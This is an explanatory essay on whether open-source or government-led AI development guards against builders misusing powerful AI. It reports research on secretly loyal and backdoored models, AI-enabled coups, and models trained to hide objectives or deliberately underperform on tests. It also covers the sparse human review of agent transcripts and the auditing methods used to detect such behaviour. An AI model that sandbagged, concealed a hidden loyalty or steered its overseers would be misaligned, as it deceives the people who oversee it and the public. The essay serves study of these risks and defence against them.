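# Open-source or government-led AI development as a safeguard against misuse by an AI system's own builders

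## Background: opaque AI projects and the two proposed remedies

Open-source development and government-led development are two proposed safeguards against misuse of a powerful AI system by its own builders. Both respond to the worry that a few people could build, out of public view, a system that can do most of the work for which companies, armies and governments now need thousands of employees, and that nothing would stop them from making it serve themselves instead of everyone else. People who favour openness want outsiders to be able to inspect and use the system. People who favour government leadership want a public authority to run the project because they think citizens have some influence over their government and very little over a private laboratory.

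An AI system's builders are the people who control what it learns to do, namely its programmers and the executives or officials who direct them. A project is opaque if its builders hide its purposes, training methods and most capable systems from outsiders. The harm builders could do depends on how capable their system is. The debate is mostly about transformative AI, meaning AI that could change economic and political power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers outcomes as extreme as a single country, company or person holding almost all power in the world.

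*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the systems that AI companies use internally, describes a more concrete hypothetical. An executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next-generation system. Nobody oversees them properly, and eventually some of them start using the system to gather power. Such a company could also acquire capabilities that until now belonged to states, including advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that go with them.

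### How the danger differs from outside misuse and runaway AI

Misuse by outsiders is the more familiar problem, as when a criminal asks a chatbot for help with malicious software or a spy steals a model. Builders can defend against outsiders by making the system refuse dangerous requests and by watching for suspicious accounts. These measures do not protect against misuse by the builders themselves, who can switch the safeguards off.

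Another related danger is an AI system that acts against everyone's wishes, including its builders'. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) distinguish this danger from misuse by builders. Their survey concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. They note that AGI could give overwhelming military, economic or political power to the groups that control it, but they focus on systems that do harm even though their owners meant well. When builders misuse a system, it works exactly as they intend, so better techniques for making AI obey its builders would reduce the risk of a runaway system but would not protect against builders with bad intentions. In 2008, Bill Hibbard had already observed in *Open Source AI* that people usually picture the threat as AI against humanity, and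 asked them to worry as well about a small group of humans using AI to take "dictatorial control".

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, find the two dangers similar enough that many of the same precautions apply to both, such as monitoring what AI systems do and preventing insiders from tampering with training. One danger can also lead to the other. In online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant reasoned that anyone attempting a coup with AI would have to trust the AI, because most people who could keep it in check would oppose the coup. A system with aims of its own could then take power for itself.

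### Training, weights and degrees of openness

Ordinary software follows instructions that programmers wrote, but most of what a modern AI model does comes from training. The programmers set up a network with a huge set of adjustable numbers, feed it text, images or other examples, and run a procedure that gradually changes the numbers until the output gets closer to what they want. In later rounds they typically reward the answers they prefer, which affects how the model treats requests and whose instructions it follows. The final numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, or train it further into something different, without asking its builders.

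Developers share their models to different degrees. The developer of a closed service keeps the weights on computers it controls. Users send requests and receive answers, and the developer can record the requests, change the model or cut a user off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it privately, and the developer cannot recall the copies, but the training data and code may stay secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and development records, so an outsider with enough hardware could in principle repeat the training and compare the results.

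Open-weight models are often called "open source", but they rarely qualify. For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body. None came with the description of its training data that the definition requires. The omission matters because training data is one place where a builder could introduce a hidden purpose.

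The definition also requires licences to allow free redistribution and forbids them from discriminating against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. For example, a developer could not release a model under an open-source licence and bar surveillance firms from using it.

### Who can see the system, and who runs it

An AI project can be open, government-led, both or neither. Openness concerns who can see and use the system, while a project is government-led if one or more governments own it, direct it or control it by contract. A company that builds a model to a defence ministry's orders is part of a government-led project even if all its staff are private employees. A company that only has to obey safety rules is not, because its own executives still decide what it builds.

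| | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| **Private** | Claude Fable 5.2, from the US company Anthropic | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot (open weights) |
| **Government-led** | Project Prometheus, a fictional US project | Switzerland's national model (weights, data and training code) |

Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to customers as a closed service. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Outsiders received a copy of that model but no say over what the company trains next. Mozilla reports that a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code.

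The standard comparison for a closed government project is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar illustrate their argument with a fictional AI counterpart, Project Prometheus, which the US government launches in 2030 to develop AI far beyond human ability. The project puts the country's leading AI work and computing power under a single authority, and its director eventually uses it to take over the state. A secret government project would be as opaque to citizens as a secret private one. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to the comparison and argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

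### The debate from 2008 to 2026

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote before large companies were racing to build such systems. One of the groups that worried him was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research institute long led by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had proposed designing an AI whose makers could prove it was friendly to humans. Hibbard asked whether the institute intended its AI to take control of the world before governments had time to react. He proposed that law and public opinion recognise AI designers as humanity's agents, and that designs be open source so that everyone else could check on the designers and look for errors.

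He accepted that malicious people could use an open design too, but relied on benign developers to stay ahead of them. He argued that democratic governments had far greater technological resources than any other institution, so they would win a race based on an open design if progress was gradual enough for politics to keep up. He was not persuaded by the comparison with nuclear secrets, because an elite that holds nuclear weapons has reason not to use them. Their use destroys productive capacity and the elite's own legitimacy, whereas an elite that uses AI selfishly becomes more powerful. His only evidence for the social benefits of openness was his own experience. Users of his open-source visualisation software had kept surprising him with their generosity. He called this evidence anecdotal, and it came from software that nobody could have used to seize power.

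Four years later Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, took up the cause with much less faith in governments. Both worked on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, so they were also defending their own way of working. They compared a "top-secret installation" staffed by a select group with open development like that of the Linux operating system. They distrusted "self-appointed elite groups", even saintly ones, and listed ways such groups go wrong: someone subverts the leadership, an outside party uses force, or a member defects for power or reward.

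Sotala and Yampolskiy write that Goertzel and Pitt want open-source development instead of regulation, while Hibbard does not offer it as an alternative to regulation. Goertzel and Pitt's 2012 paper is a little more hedged than this summary. They argue mainly that government controls are unlikely and would not work. Countries that banned AGI research would fall behind those that continued, foreign inspectors would struggle to find a hidden programme, and nobody has a rigorous test for where ordinary AI ends and AGI begins. These objections to a ban apply much less to a government that builds AI itself. Goertzel and Pitt also concede that terrorists could copy an open project and make something dangerous from it, and they saw no rigorous way to balance that risk against the risks of secrecy.

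The case for openness gained major financial backing in December 2015, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. The announcement also called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". That wording appears in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and in the copy that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. The copy on OpenAI's own site reads "as possible", without the caveat about safety.

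The founders thought this would help for two reasons. First, the technology would be spread widely, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wrote in March 2016 that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. Second, the institution was supposed to put a good outcome for all above its own interest.

OpenAI's founders were discussing limits to openness within weeks of its launch. On 2 January 2016, after a correspondent had warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might be dangerous, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, replied that the danger depended on two conditions: a "hard takeoff", meaning a very fast jump in AI's power, and safe AI being harder to build than unsafe AI (reproduced in Willison, 2024). If both held, he argued, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with overwhelming amounts of hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded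 that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured sharing everything for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange to defend itself in a lawsuit Musk had brought.

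Under Sutskever's reading of "open," a laboratory promises to share only the benefits of its work, so outsiders depend on its builders to keep that promise. If the laboratory also published its science, outsiders could build on it whatever the laboratory did next. Goertzel noticed early that OpenAI had not committed itself to long-term openness.

Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues also petitioned for transparent AI. They wanted the whole human race to develop AI for itself, without small groups foisting it on everyone else. They asked for transparency about both how AI works and what it is used for. A developer can publish a model's weights without disclosing what the model is used for. The petitioners admitted that closed development had far more money, computing power and people.

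The need for money soon changed OpenAI too. OpenAI says its leaders realised in 2017 that AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, and they began to plan a for-profit company. Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. OpenAI says the others refused because they thought giving any individual absolute control went against the mission. This is one side's version of a dispute in court, though emails from the time support part of it. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk in September 2017 that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", even though he had said he did not want it. The founders had set up OpenAI partly because they feared that someone elsewhere would gain such control, and less than two years later they had the same fear about one another. Musk left the board in February 2018, and in March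 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company inside the non-profit.

Musk's lawsuit revived the public argument about openness in 2024, and the work on AI-enabled coups and internal use followed in 2025. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 a major US laboratory resumed releasing open weights, while officials in Washington debated a ban and decided against it. The idea of government control also returned. Ackerman (2026) argued for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, and the R Street Institute (2026) argued against it in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*.

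As of late 2026, private companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. In Raschka's 3 December comparison of publicly available models, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models, about three months behind the closed ones, and Amazon's Ergo leads the American open-weight models. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

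## How builders could turn an AI project to their own benefit

Hibbard's case for openness begins with the fact that people in modern societies specialise, so experts make many important decisions for others. Legislators write laws for citizens, and executives run companies for shareholders. These experts are the agents of the people they act for, and agents can become corrupt, which for Hibbard means serving their own interests at those people's expense. He regards transparency as an essential protection because it lets people learn what their agents decide and in what circumstances.

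He adds that building AI beyond human ability will take extreme expertise and large resources, which powerful government and corporate leaders control. Such AI will affect humanity more than any previous technology. He concludes that its designers and the people who control the resources represent the interests of all humanity, "whether they like it or not". Neither the law nor public opinion treats them as humanity's agents, so they may feel no duty to anyone outside the project. Even builders who accept the duty would be strongly tempted to break it, because the stakes are high.

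The weakest step in Hibbard's argument is the claim that AI builders are everyone's agents. Executives agree to act for shareholders, who can vote them out, but humanity has not appointed any AI designers and cannot dismiss them. A sceptic could say that builders owe strangers only what a factory owner owes the neighbours, which is to avoid harming them. Most of the argument works on that weaker assumption too, because a factory owner who can dump waste in the river unseen has a motive to do it whether or not the neighbours are clients. Hibbard needs the stronger claim only to show that outsiders have a right to see the design, not just an interest in seeing it. In either case, transparency protects outsiders only if someone who discovers misconduct can stop it.

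Hibbard contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose use would hurt the elite that holds them, and this strengthens the point about temptation. He adds that AI can help its owners prevent others from developing AI, which is much less true of nuclear or biological weapons. He probably overstates the contrast, since a state can gain much from nuclear weapons by threatening to use them. But a threat works only if its target knows about it, while an AI system can earn money or influence every day, and its builders could misuse it during work that looks normal.

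### How AI could make helpers unnecessary

People in power have always needed other people to carry out their plans. Hadshar, in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, gave the examples of launching a coup, running Amazon and invading a country. Each takes many willing people, and because they sometimes refuse, there is a limit to how outrageous the plan can be. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. Soldiers have often refused to assist in coups, and whistleblowers make it harder for companies to get away with wrongdoing.

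In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could weaken this check: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. They discuss systems far more capable than those that existed when they published in April 2025.

An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one leader, who then no longer needs human cooperation. This can happen without anyone planning it. In one scenario, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would reduce productivity. The system will therefore carry out unethical instructions if they are legal, including some that could later help the leader seize power. Even well-meaning builders would find it hard to specify something better. Laws, instructions and moral norms often conflict,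 and an AI system may not be able to tell whether an order is legal, because it may know too little about the situation or its operators may give it false information.

There is some evidence that models favour whoever they report to, even without being trained to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models from different companies whether a fictional firm should cut an investment. The cut would reduce later revenue but raise short-term earnings, on which the chief executive's $250,000 bonus depended. Two sentences in the instructions told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every version told it to be objective.

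When the firm was about to miss the bonus target, models reporting to the chief executive shifted their recommendations 8.1 percentage points towards a full cut, compared with 4.3 points for models reporting to the auditor. The difference is small and statistically weak on its own (p = 0.065). Four of the models showed a clearer difference in a follow-up, shifting by 12.2 points if the bonus went to their own supervisor and by 4.2 if it went to another executive. Three of the original eight showed no significant shift in the chief executive's favour, and all eight were fairly old by the time the study appeared. Slanting investment advice is also much less serious than helping someone take over a company or a country.

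A secretly loyal system appears to serve its users while it advances someone else's interests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar distinguish this from a simple backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour on a few rare inputs. A secretly loyal system would adapt to serve its hidden beneficiary in situations nobody had planned for. In 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model such a loyalty without anyone noticing. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) that researchers can already train demonstration versions into open-weight models, and that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs miss them.

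Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think an executive at a leading AI project is the person most likely to misuse it. An executive whose AI workforce was loyal only to them could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal too, and that generation could do the same to its successors. A government might eventually deploy one of these later models without knowing that it was loyal to the executive.

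In an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that the employees best placed to give a model hidden aims are probably those who run the last stages of training. If they could read the code for the tests that look for such aims, they could train the model to pass without help from the colleagues who run the tests. He gave this as a reason to keep the two teams separate.

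Exclusive access means that a small group can use AI capabilities that nobody else can match. *AI-enabled coups* gives a rough estimate of the scale. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough hardware for 10²³ calculations per second, while estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion human-equivalent workers.

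A company might get far ahead of its competitors, and a few people inside it might then get far ahead of their colleagues. Companies have good reasons to keep their most dangerous capabilities away from the public, and even from most employees. A chief executive could demand an exemption from these restrictions, for example by arguing that unrestricted access saves time. Researchers currently need access to powerful models to do their jobs, but once AI does the research, the company no longer has to give them that access.

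Each of these dangers makes the others worse. A leader with exclusive access to the best AI researchers could plant a secret loyalty that nobody else had the tools to find. The system could then increase the leader's advantage by giving the leader full help and everyone else poor advice. It could also deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimated its capabilities.

### Four conditions for large-scale misuse

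It follows that builders need four things before they can turn a project to their own benefit on a large scale.

| Condition | What it gives the builders | What they face without it |
|---|---|---|
| Control over training | A system that obeys or favours them | A system that refuses improper requests |
| Concealment | Time to act before anyone objects | Dismissal, prosecution or public outcry |
| A lead over rivals | Capabilities that opponents cannot match | Opponents whose AI can expose or counter the plan |
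| Deployment that yields money or power | Revenue, influence or force | A capable system that changes nothing outside the project |

How much secrecy and how large a lead the builders need depends on the plan. They have to hide what they are doing only while someone else can still stop them. An executive whom nobody could stop could openly build an AI workforce loyal only to them, and a head of state might claim a legal right to one. Giving an AI system a secret loyalty takes a smaller lead, because the builders only have to hide it well enough that auditors don't find it.

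Builders could also benefit from deploying AI without involving the armed forces. Hibbard worried in 2008 that machines able to do every job would make their owners very rich and leave most people with no way to support themselves. Hadshar described to Qureshi a future in which AI companies and governments use their AI workforces mostly for softer methods, such as turning the public against their opponents and striking deals with other powerful organisations. In this scenario, elections continue, but a small group makes the important decisions. A government that got its revenue from the AI industry might also care less about its citizens, as some oil-rich autocracies do.

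### The Grok incidents of 2025

Two incidents at Elon Musk's company xAI show much milder forms of the problem. Both concern its chatbot, Grok.

On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message, of the Grok bot on Musk's social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that for a few hours the bot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when asked about a baseball player's statistics. xAI, Grok's developer, said an "unauthorized modification" had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy.

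xAI said that the person who changed Grok's prompt had bypassed its review process for such changes, according to a company statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised further checks and, IT-Online reported, started publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. If the company's account is right, a single insider with access to the prompt may have been able to change what a widely used chatbot told the public about politics, without retraining the model.

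The other incident began when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about it and then answered "Israel". Another user asked the same question and got "Palestine", after Grok had looked for its own past statements. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of the arguments on each side.

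Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody at xAI had intended Grok to look up Musk's views. The system prompt did not mention Musk, and it told Grok to look for sources representing all sides. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July, saying that when asked what it thought, Grok reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI added an instruction that Grok must not base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

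Davidson was harsher on Musk in the AXRP interview, accusing him of shamelessly altering Grok's prompts to promote political views Musk liked. The public record of these two incidents does not establish that Musk ordered anything. In a way, the July incident is more troubling if nobody ordered it, because then a model can come to favour its owner by accident. Users caught it because Grok displayed its searches. They would have had a harder time if the model had absorbed Musk's opinions in training and stated them as its own.

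They also had little information from xAI. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that the company had not published the report on capabilities and risks that leading developers usually release with a new model. An xAI adviser said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but did not give the results.

### When the risk of getting caught would deter builders

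Outsiders noticed both problems with Grok quickly, and nobody stood to gain very much from them. Builders who were considering something bigger would have to weigh a larger prize against the chance of getting caught. Call the prize G, the loss if someone catches them L, and the chance of detection d. On average, misuse pays when

(1 − d)G > dL,

which is the same as d < G/(G + L). Nobody knows the real values, so the numbers that follow are purely illustrative.

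Suppose that L, the builders' loss if they are caught, is 50. If the prize is worth 100, the chance of detection has to exceed 67% before builders can expect to lose by misusing the system. If the prize is worth 1,000, the chance has to exceed 95%. So the larger the prize, the closer detection must come to certainty. Harsher penalties also help. With a prize of 1,000, a loss of just over 500 would make 67% detection sufficient. But courts can take only so much from anyone, and builders who seized enough power could escape punishment, so detection helps only if it comes before that point.

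Passing a secret loyalty down through several generations of models would give auditors more than one chance to find it. If they had a 50% chance of spotting it in each of five generations, and these chances were independent, they would catch it 97% of the time. The chances probably would not be independent, because the builders could train every generation to pass the same tests. But the builders would also have to worry about future tests. Davidson pointed out that five years later, someone might use a new method to examine a stored copy of an old model and discover what the company had done.

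The formula assumes that builders care only about the average outcome. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, thought real executives would be more cautious, because they already have comfortable lives and a model that can hide its loyalty to them might also be hiding aims of its own. He suggested that even a 5% chance of this should deter them. Davidson replied that a company ready to release a model has already accepted some risk of this kind, and he did not see why adding a secret loyalty would increase it much. He conceded that plotters would probably have to deploy their system faster than their competitors, which would make the plan more dangerous for them too.

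### Whether employees would refuse or leak

Employees are a serious obstacle to misuse today. Davidson said that if a company asked its whole staff to keep quiet about a coup, the plan would backfire. Filan added that people move between AI companies fairly often, which makes very large secrets hard to keep.

This protection depends on how much of the work people still do and see. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collected the companies' own figures. By November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, were doing research and engineering there at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation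 was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

Other AI systems check most of this work. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people see at most about one in a million transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI laboratories.

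People at these companies still set the overall direction and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. But an AI adviser can influence those decisions. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which researchers secretly assigned each participant's AI agent an option to favour, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that have aims of their own, but an executive who had planted a secret loyalty in a model would benefit from the same lack of human review.

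Employees can still refuse an order they recognise as wrong. Judging by the figures, though, they seem to be getting less likely to come across one, because a growing share of orders goes to machines.

### Whether rivals would catch up

A lead over rivals is currently the hardest of the four conditions for builders to meet. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observed in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. She worries that a lead of a few months may soon matter much more, because if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the company in front could develop vastly more powerful systems before the others reach the level it started from.

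Davidson put a 40% chance on an extreme speedup in which better software alone delivers three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research. At that pace, nine times the normal one, a company three months ahead would have a lead equal to more than two years of ordinary progress.

*AI-enabled coups* also presents evidence that rivals could keep up with a leading project. Four groups trained models near the frontier between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The cost of training a frontier model was rising about 2.5-fold a year, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling threefold a year, so latecomers could cheaply match a frontier model's performance a year or two later. Competitors may also steal a model's weights. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar still expect the number of frontier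 projects to fall, because of rising costs, faster progress by the leader and perhaps a government decision to merge projects.

They may be wrong about that, and even one serious competitor would help a lot. Davidson told AXRP that two companies with separately developed systems could have each system examine the other for secret loyalties. An army could give one company's AI control of its equipment and let the other's shut it down. Finding that one system was secretly loyal would give little reason to suspect the other of serving the same person. But a competitor can provide this check only if its AI is good enough to understand the system it is examining.

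### Whether the state would stop them

Unlike governments, AI companies have no armies or police, and Davidson listed several reasons why a company would find it hard to overcome this. Armed forces already guard against foreign spies and sabotage. They also use many different specialised systems, and a general-purpose model would have to compromise a large number of them without human reviewers or other AI systems noticing. He thought this might be impossible. When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, by a company or by the government's own leaders, Davidson said 10% and called the number "very made up".

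Cotra argues that a state could lose this advantage without anyone attacking it. Governments will increasingly need AI to protect people from other AI, such as by repairing software before attackers break into it. If one company's systems became far better than the rest, police and armed forces might have to rely on that company, and the public might have to rely on Claude "to protect ourselves from Claude". If the systems were loyal to the company, the government would in effect be staffed by double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons. All of this depends on AI progress being fast enough for one company to leave everyone else behind. One reader of her essay thought it more likely that the government would take over the AI companies, wholly or in part, with similar dangers.

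Another, broader reason to expect resistance is that almost everyone would lose if a tiny group took control, including many people who are now powerful and the staff of other AI companies. Hadshar accepted this in her interview with Qureshi, but doubted that these people would organise in time. AI could change things faster than institutions can respond, and people might mistake a permanent shift of power for ordinary corruption. A war or mass unemployment could distract them. Those with money invested in AI might also become so rich that they lost interest in resisting.

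Cotra is wary of trying to keep several companies equally advanced, because a closer race leaves each less time to make its systems safe. She is more interested in two legal requirements. One would make companies sell access to any model they use internally, which would reduce the builders' lead over everyone else. The other would make them train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training the models to do otherwise. A third party would have to verify that companies complied with either requirement.

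## What outsiders can learn by inspecting a model

Openness protects people from an AI system's builders only if outsiders can find what the builders have hidden, and find it in time to stop them. Hibbard and other supporters of openness rely on independent readers to do this. But such readers have a mixed record even with ordinary software, and a model's weights are much harder to read than a program.

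### Two backdoors in published software

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that gives someone access or control without the user's knowledge. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a programmer who said he was not a security researcher, found one in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools for Linux. Remote logins had started using a lot of processing power, and when he timed them they took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced the delay to a component of XZ that someone had altered, probably to let an attacker into the machine.

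Reading XZ's public source code would probably not have exposed the backdoor. Most of the malicious code looked like test files, and another part was only in the packaged releases. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explained that someone who looked at the public code repository would have seen nothing wrong.

Openness helped much more once Freund was suspicious. He could inspect the software and publish what he found without asking permission. Other programmers extracted the malicious code and wrote a script to identify vulnerable machines. The first compromised release was then about a month old, and few Linux distributions had adopted it outside test versions. Catching it that early was partly luck, because a backdoor that did not slow down logins might have lasted much longer.

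The second backdoor concerns Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm that generates random numbers for encryption. Anyone who can predict these numbers can read the encrypted data. The algorithm became part of a US government standard in 2006, and cryptographers worried about it because the National Security Agency (NSA) had helped develop it, according to iTnews' *NIST formally chops NSA-tainted random number generator*. Threatpost reported that it was the default in a software library used in many encryption products. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) recounts that in September 2013, documents leaked by former contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had sabotaged the algorithm.

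The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes the standard, advised against the algorithm as soon as the news broke. It dropped the algorithm from its draft guidance the following April, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). By then the algorithm had been public for years. Readers could argue that it might contain a weakness, but they could not tell from the text whether the NSA had put one there deliberately. The evidence for that came from a leak, and NIST acted only afterwards.

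### Why weights are harder to inspect than code

Programmers write source code partly for other people to read. They name its parts, and each line does something definite, so a careful reader could find a line that sends the author a copy of every message. A model's weights, by contrast, are numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has about 70 billion of them, and a tendency to favour one politician could depend on small changes to a great many. Inspectors therefore learn about a model mostly by running experiments on it, and the experiments they can run depend on their access.

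| Access | What an inspector can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Compare answers across topics, languages and users | Behaviour that nobody thinks to test |
| Weights | Also write the start of the model's answers, examine its internal activity, retrain it and keep a permanent copy | Where a behaviour came from and who wanted it |
| Training data, code and records | Also search for the examples that taught a behaviour and repeat parts of the training | Anything the builders left out of what they published |

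Inspectors who can only query a model depend on the company that runs it, which can change the model between tests or recognise an auditor's account and treat it differently. If the weights are published, everyone who downloads them can test the same fixed file.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much various tools help an investigator find a model's hidden behaviour. The researchers produced 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per examination and succeeded if any of them was correct.

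With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of examinations. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second AI system to write varied texts for the model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools for examining the model's internal activity helped with some versions but not others, and one reduced success to 22.3%. None did as well overall as the best questioning tools.

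Open weights can still help, because several of the better questioning tools require control over the exact text that goes into the model. Anyone with the weights has that control, but a closed service can withhold it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator, a small model, sometimes ignored or misread good evidence, so a stronger one might get more out of the internal tools. Success also varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour in, so no single percentage describes how well auditing works.

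Auditors who could only ask questions also missed the demonstration loyalties mentioned earlier, from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. We don't yet know whether auditors who can look inside a model would do better, and Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists this question as a direction for further work.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which teams with different access to a model looked for the same hidden objective. The objective came from a common training method in which a second AI system, called a reward model, scores a chatbot's answers roughly as a person would. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot may learn to exploit these mistakes instead of giving good answers.

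Anthropic's researchers made up 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They taught the model Claude 3.5 Haiku that the mistakes were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model then exploited the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it never to admit to this aim.

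Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. Their access to the model and its training data varied, and one team got no training data. After an open-ended investigation, every team learned about one of the 52 behaviours. They had to explain what caused it and list the model's other bad behaviours with the same cause.

Three teams gave the right answer, and the team without training data failed. The successful teams had asked the model to rate its own personality, written the beginnings of its answers to trick it into revealing secrets, and examined its internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which break that activity down into "features" that people can often interpret. The decisive step was finding the few training documents that described the reward models' mistakes. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. That researcher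 gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active, and found training documents that activated the same ones.

Anthropic's researchers were astonished at first by how well the features worked for finding relevant training documents, but later found the same documents with an ordinary search for text about unintended AI behaviour. The features were more useful for explaining a particular action, such as adding chocolate to an omelette. A search for similar text found only recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward models' mistakes. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that the features were causing the model to add chocolate.

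The game is good evidence that training data can help, but it was much easier than catching dishonest builders. The teams knew that something was wrong with the model and were given a clue. Their data included the incriminating documents, which builders with something to hide would remove before publishing. Anthropic also warns that a real model's problems may not come from a small, identifiable part of its data. The teams also differed in their access to the model, and four teams are too few to show how much of the difference in their results was due to the data.

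In a follow-up later in 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built the same kind of model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it publicly with its training data. Automated questioning produced almost no confessions from the finished model, even when the questioner already knew the hidden objective. Inside the model, the researchers found a feature that became active when the model exploited the reward models' mistakes. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who did not know the objective might not have recognised the clue. No team tested this by searching for the objective without knowing it.

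### What the undetectability theorem rules out

Better tools may not solve every problem, because there are backdoors that no practical test can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest firm could add a backdoor and sell customers a way to guarantee approval, such as changing the last few digits of the amount they request.

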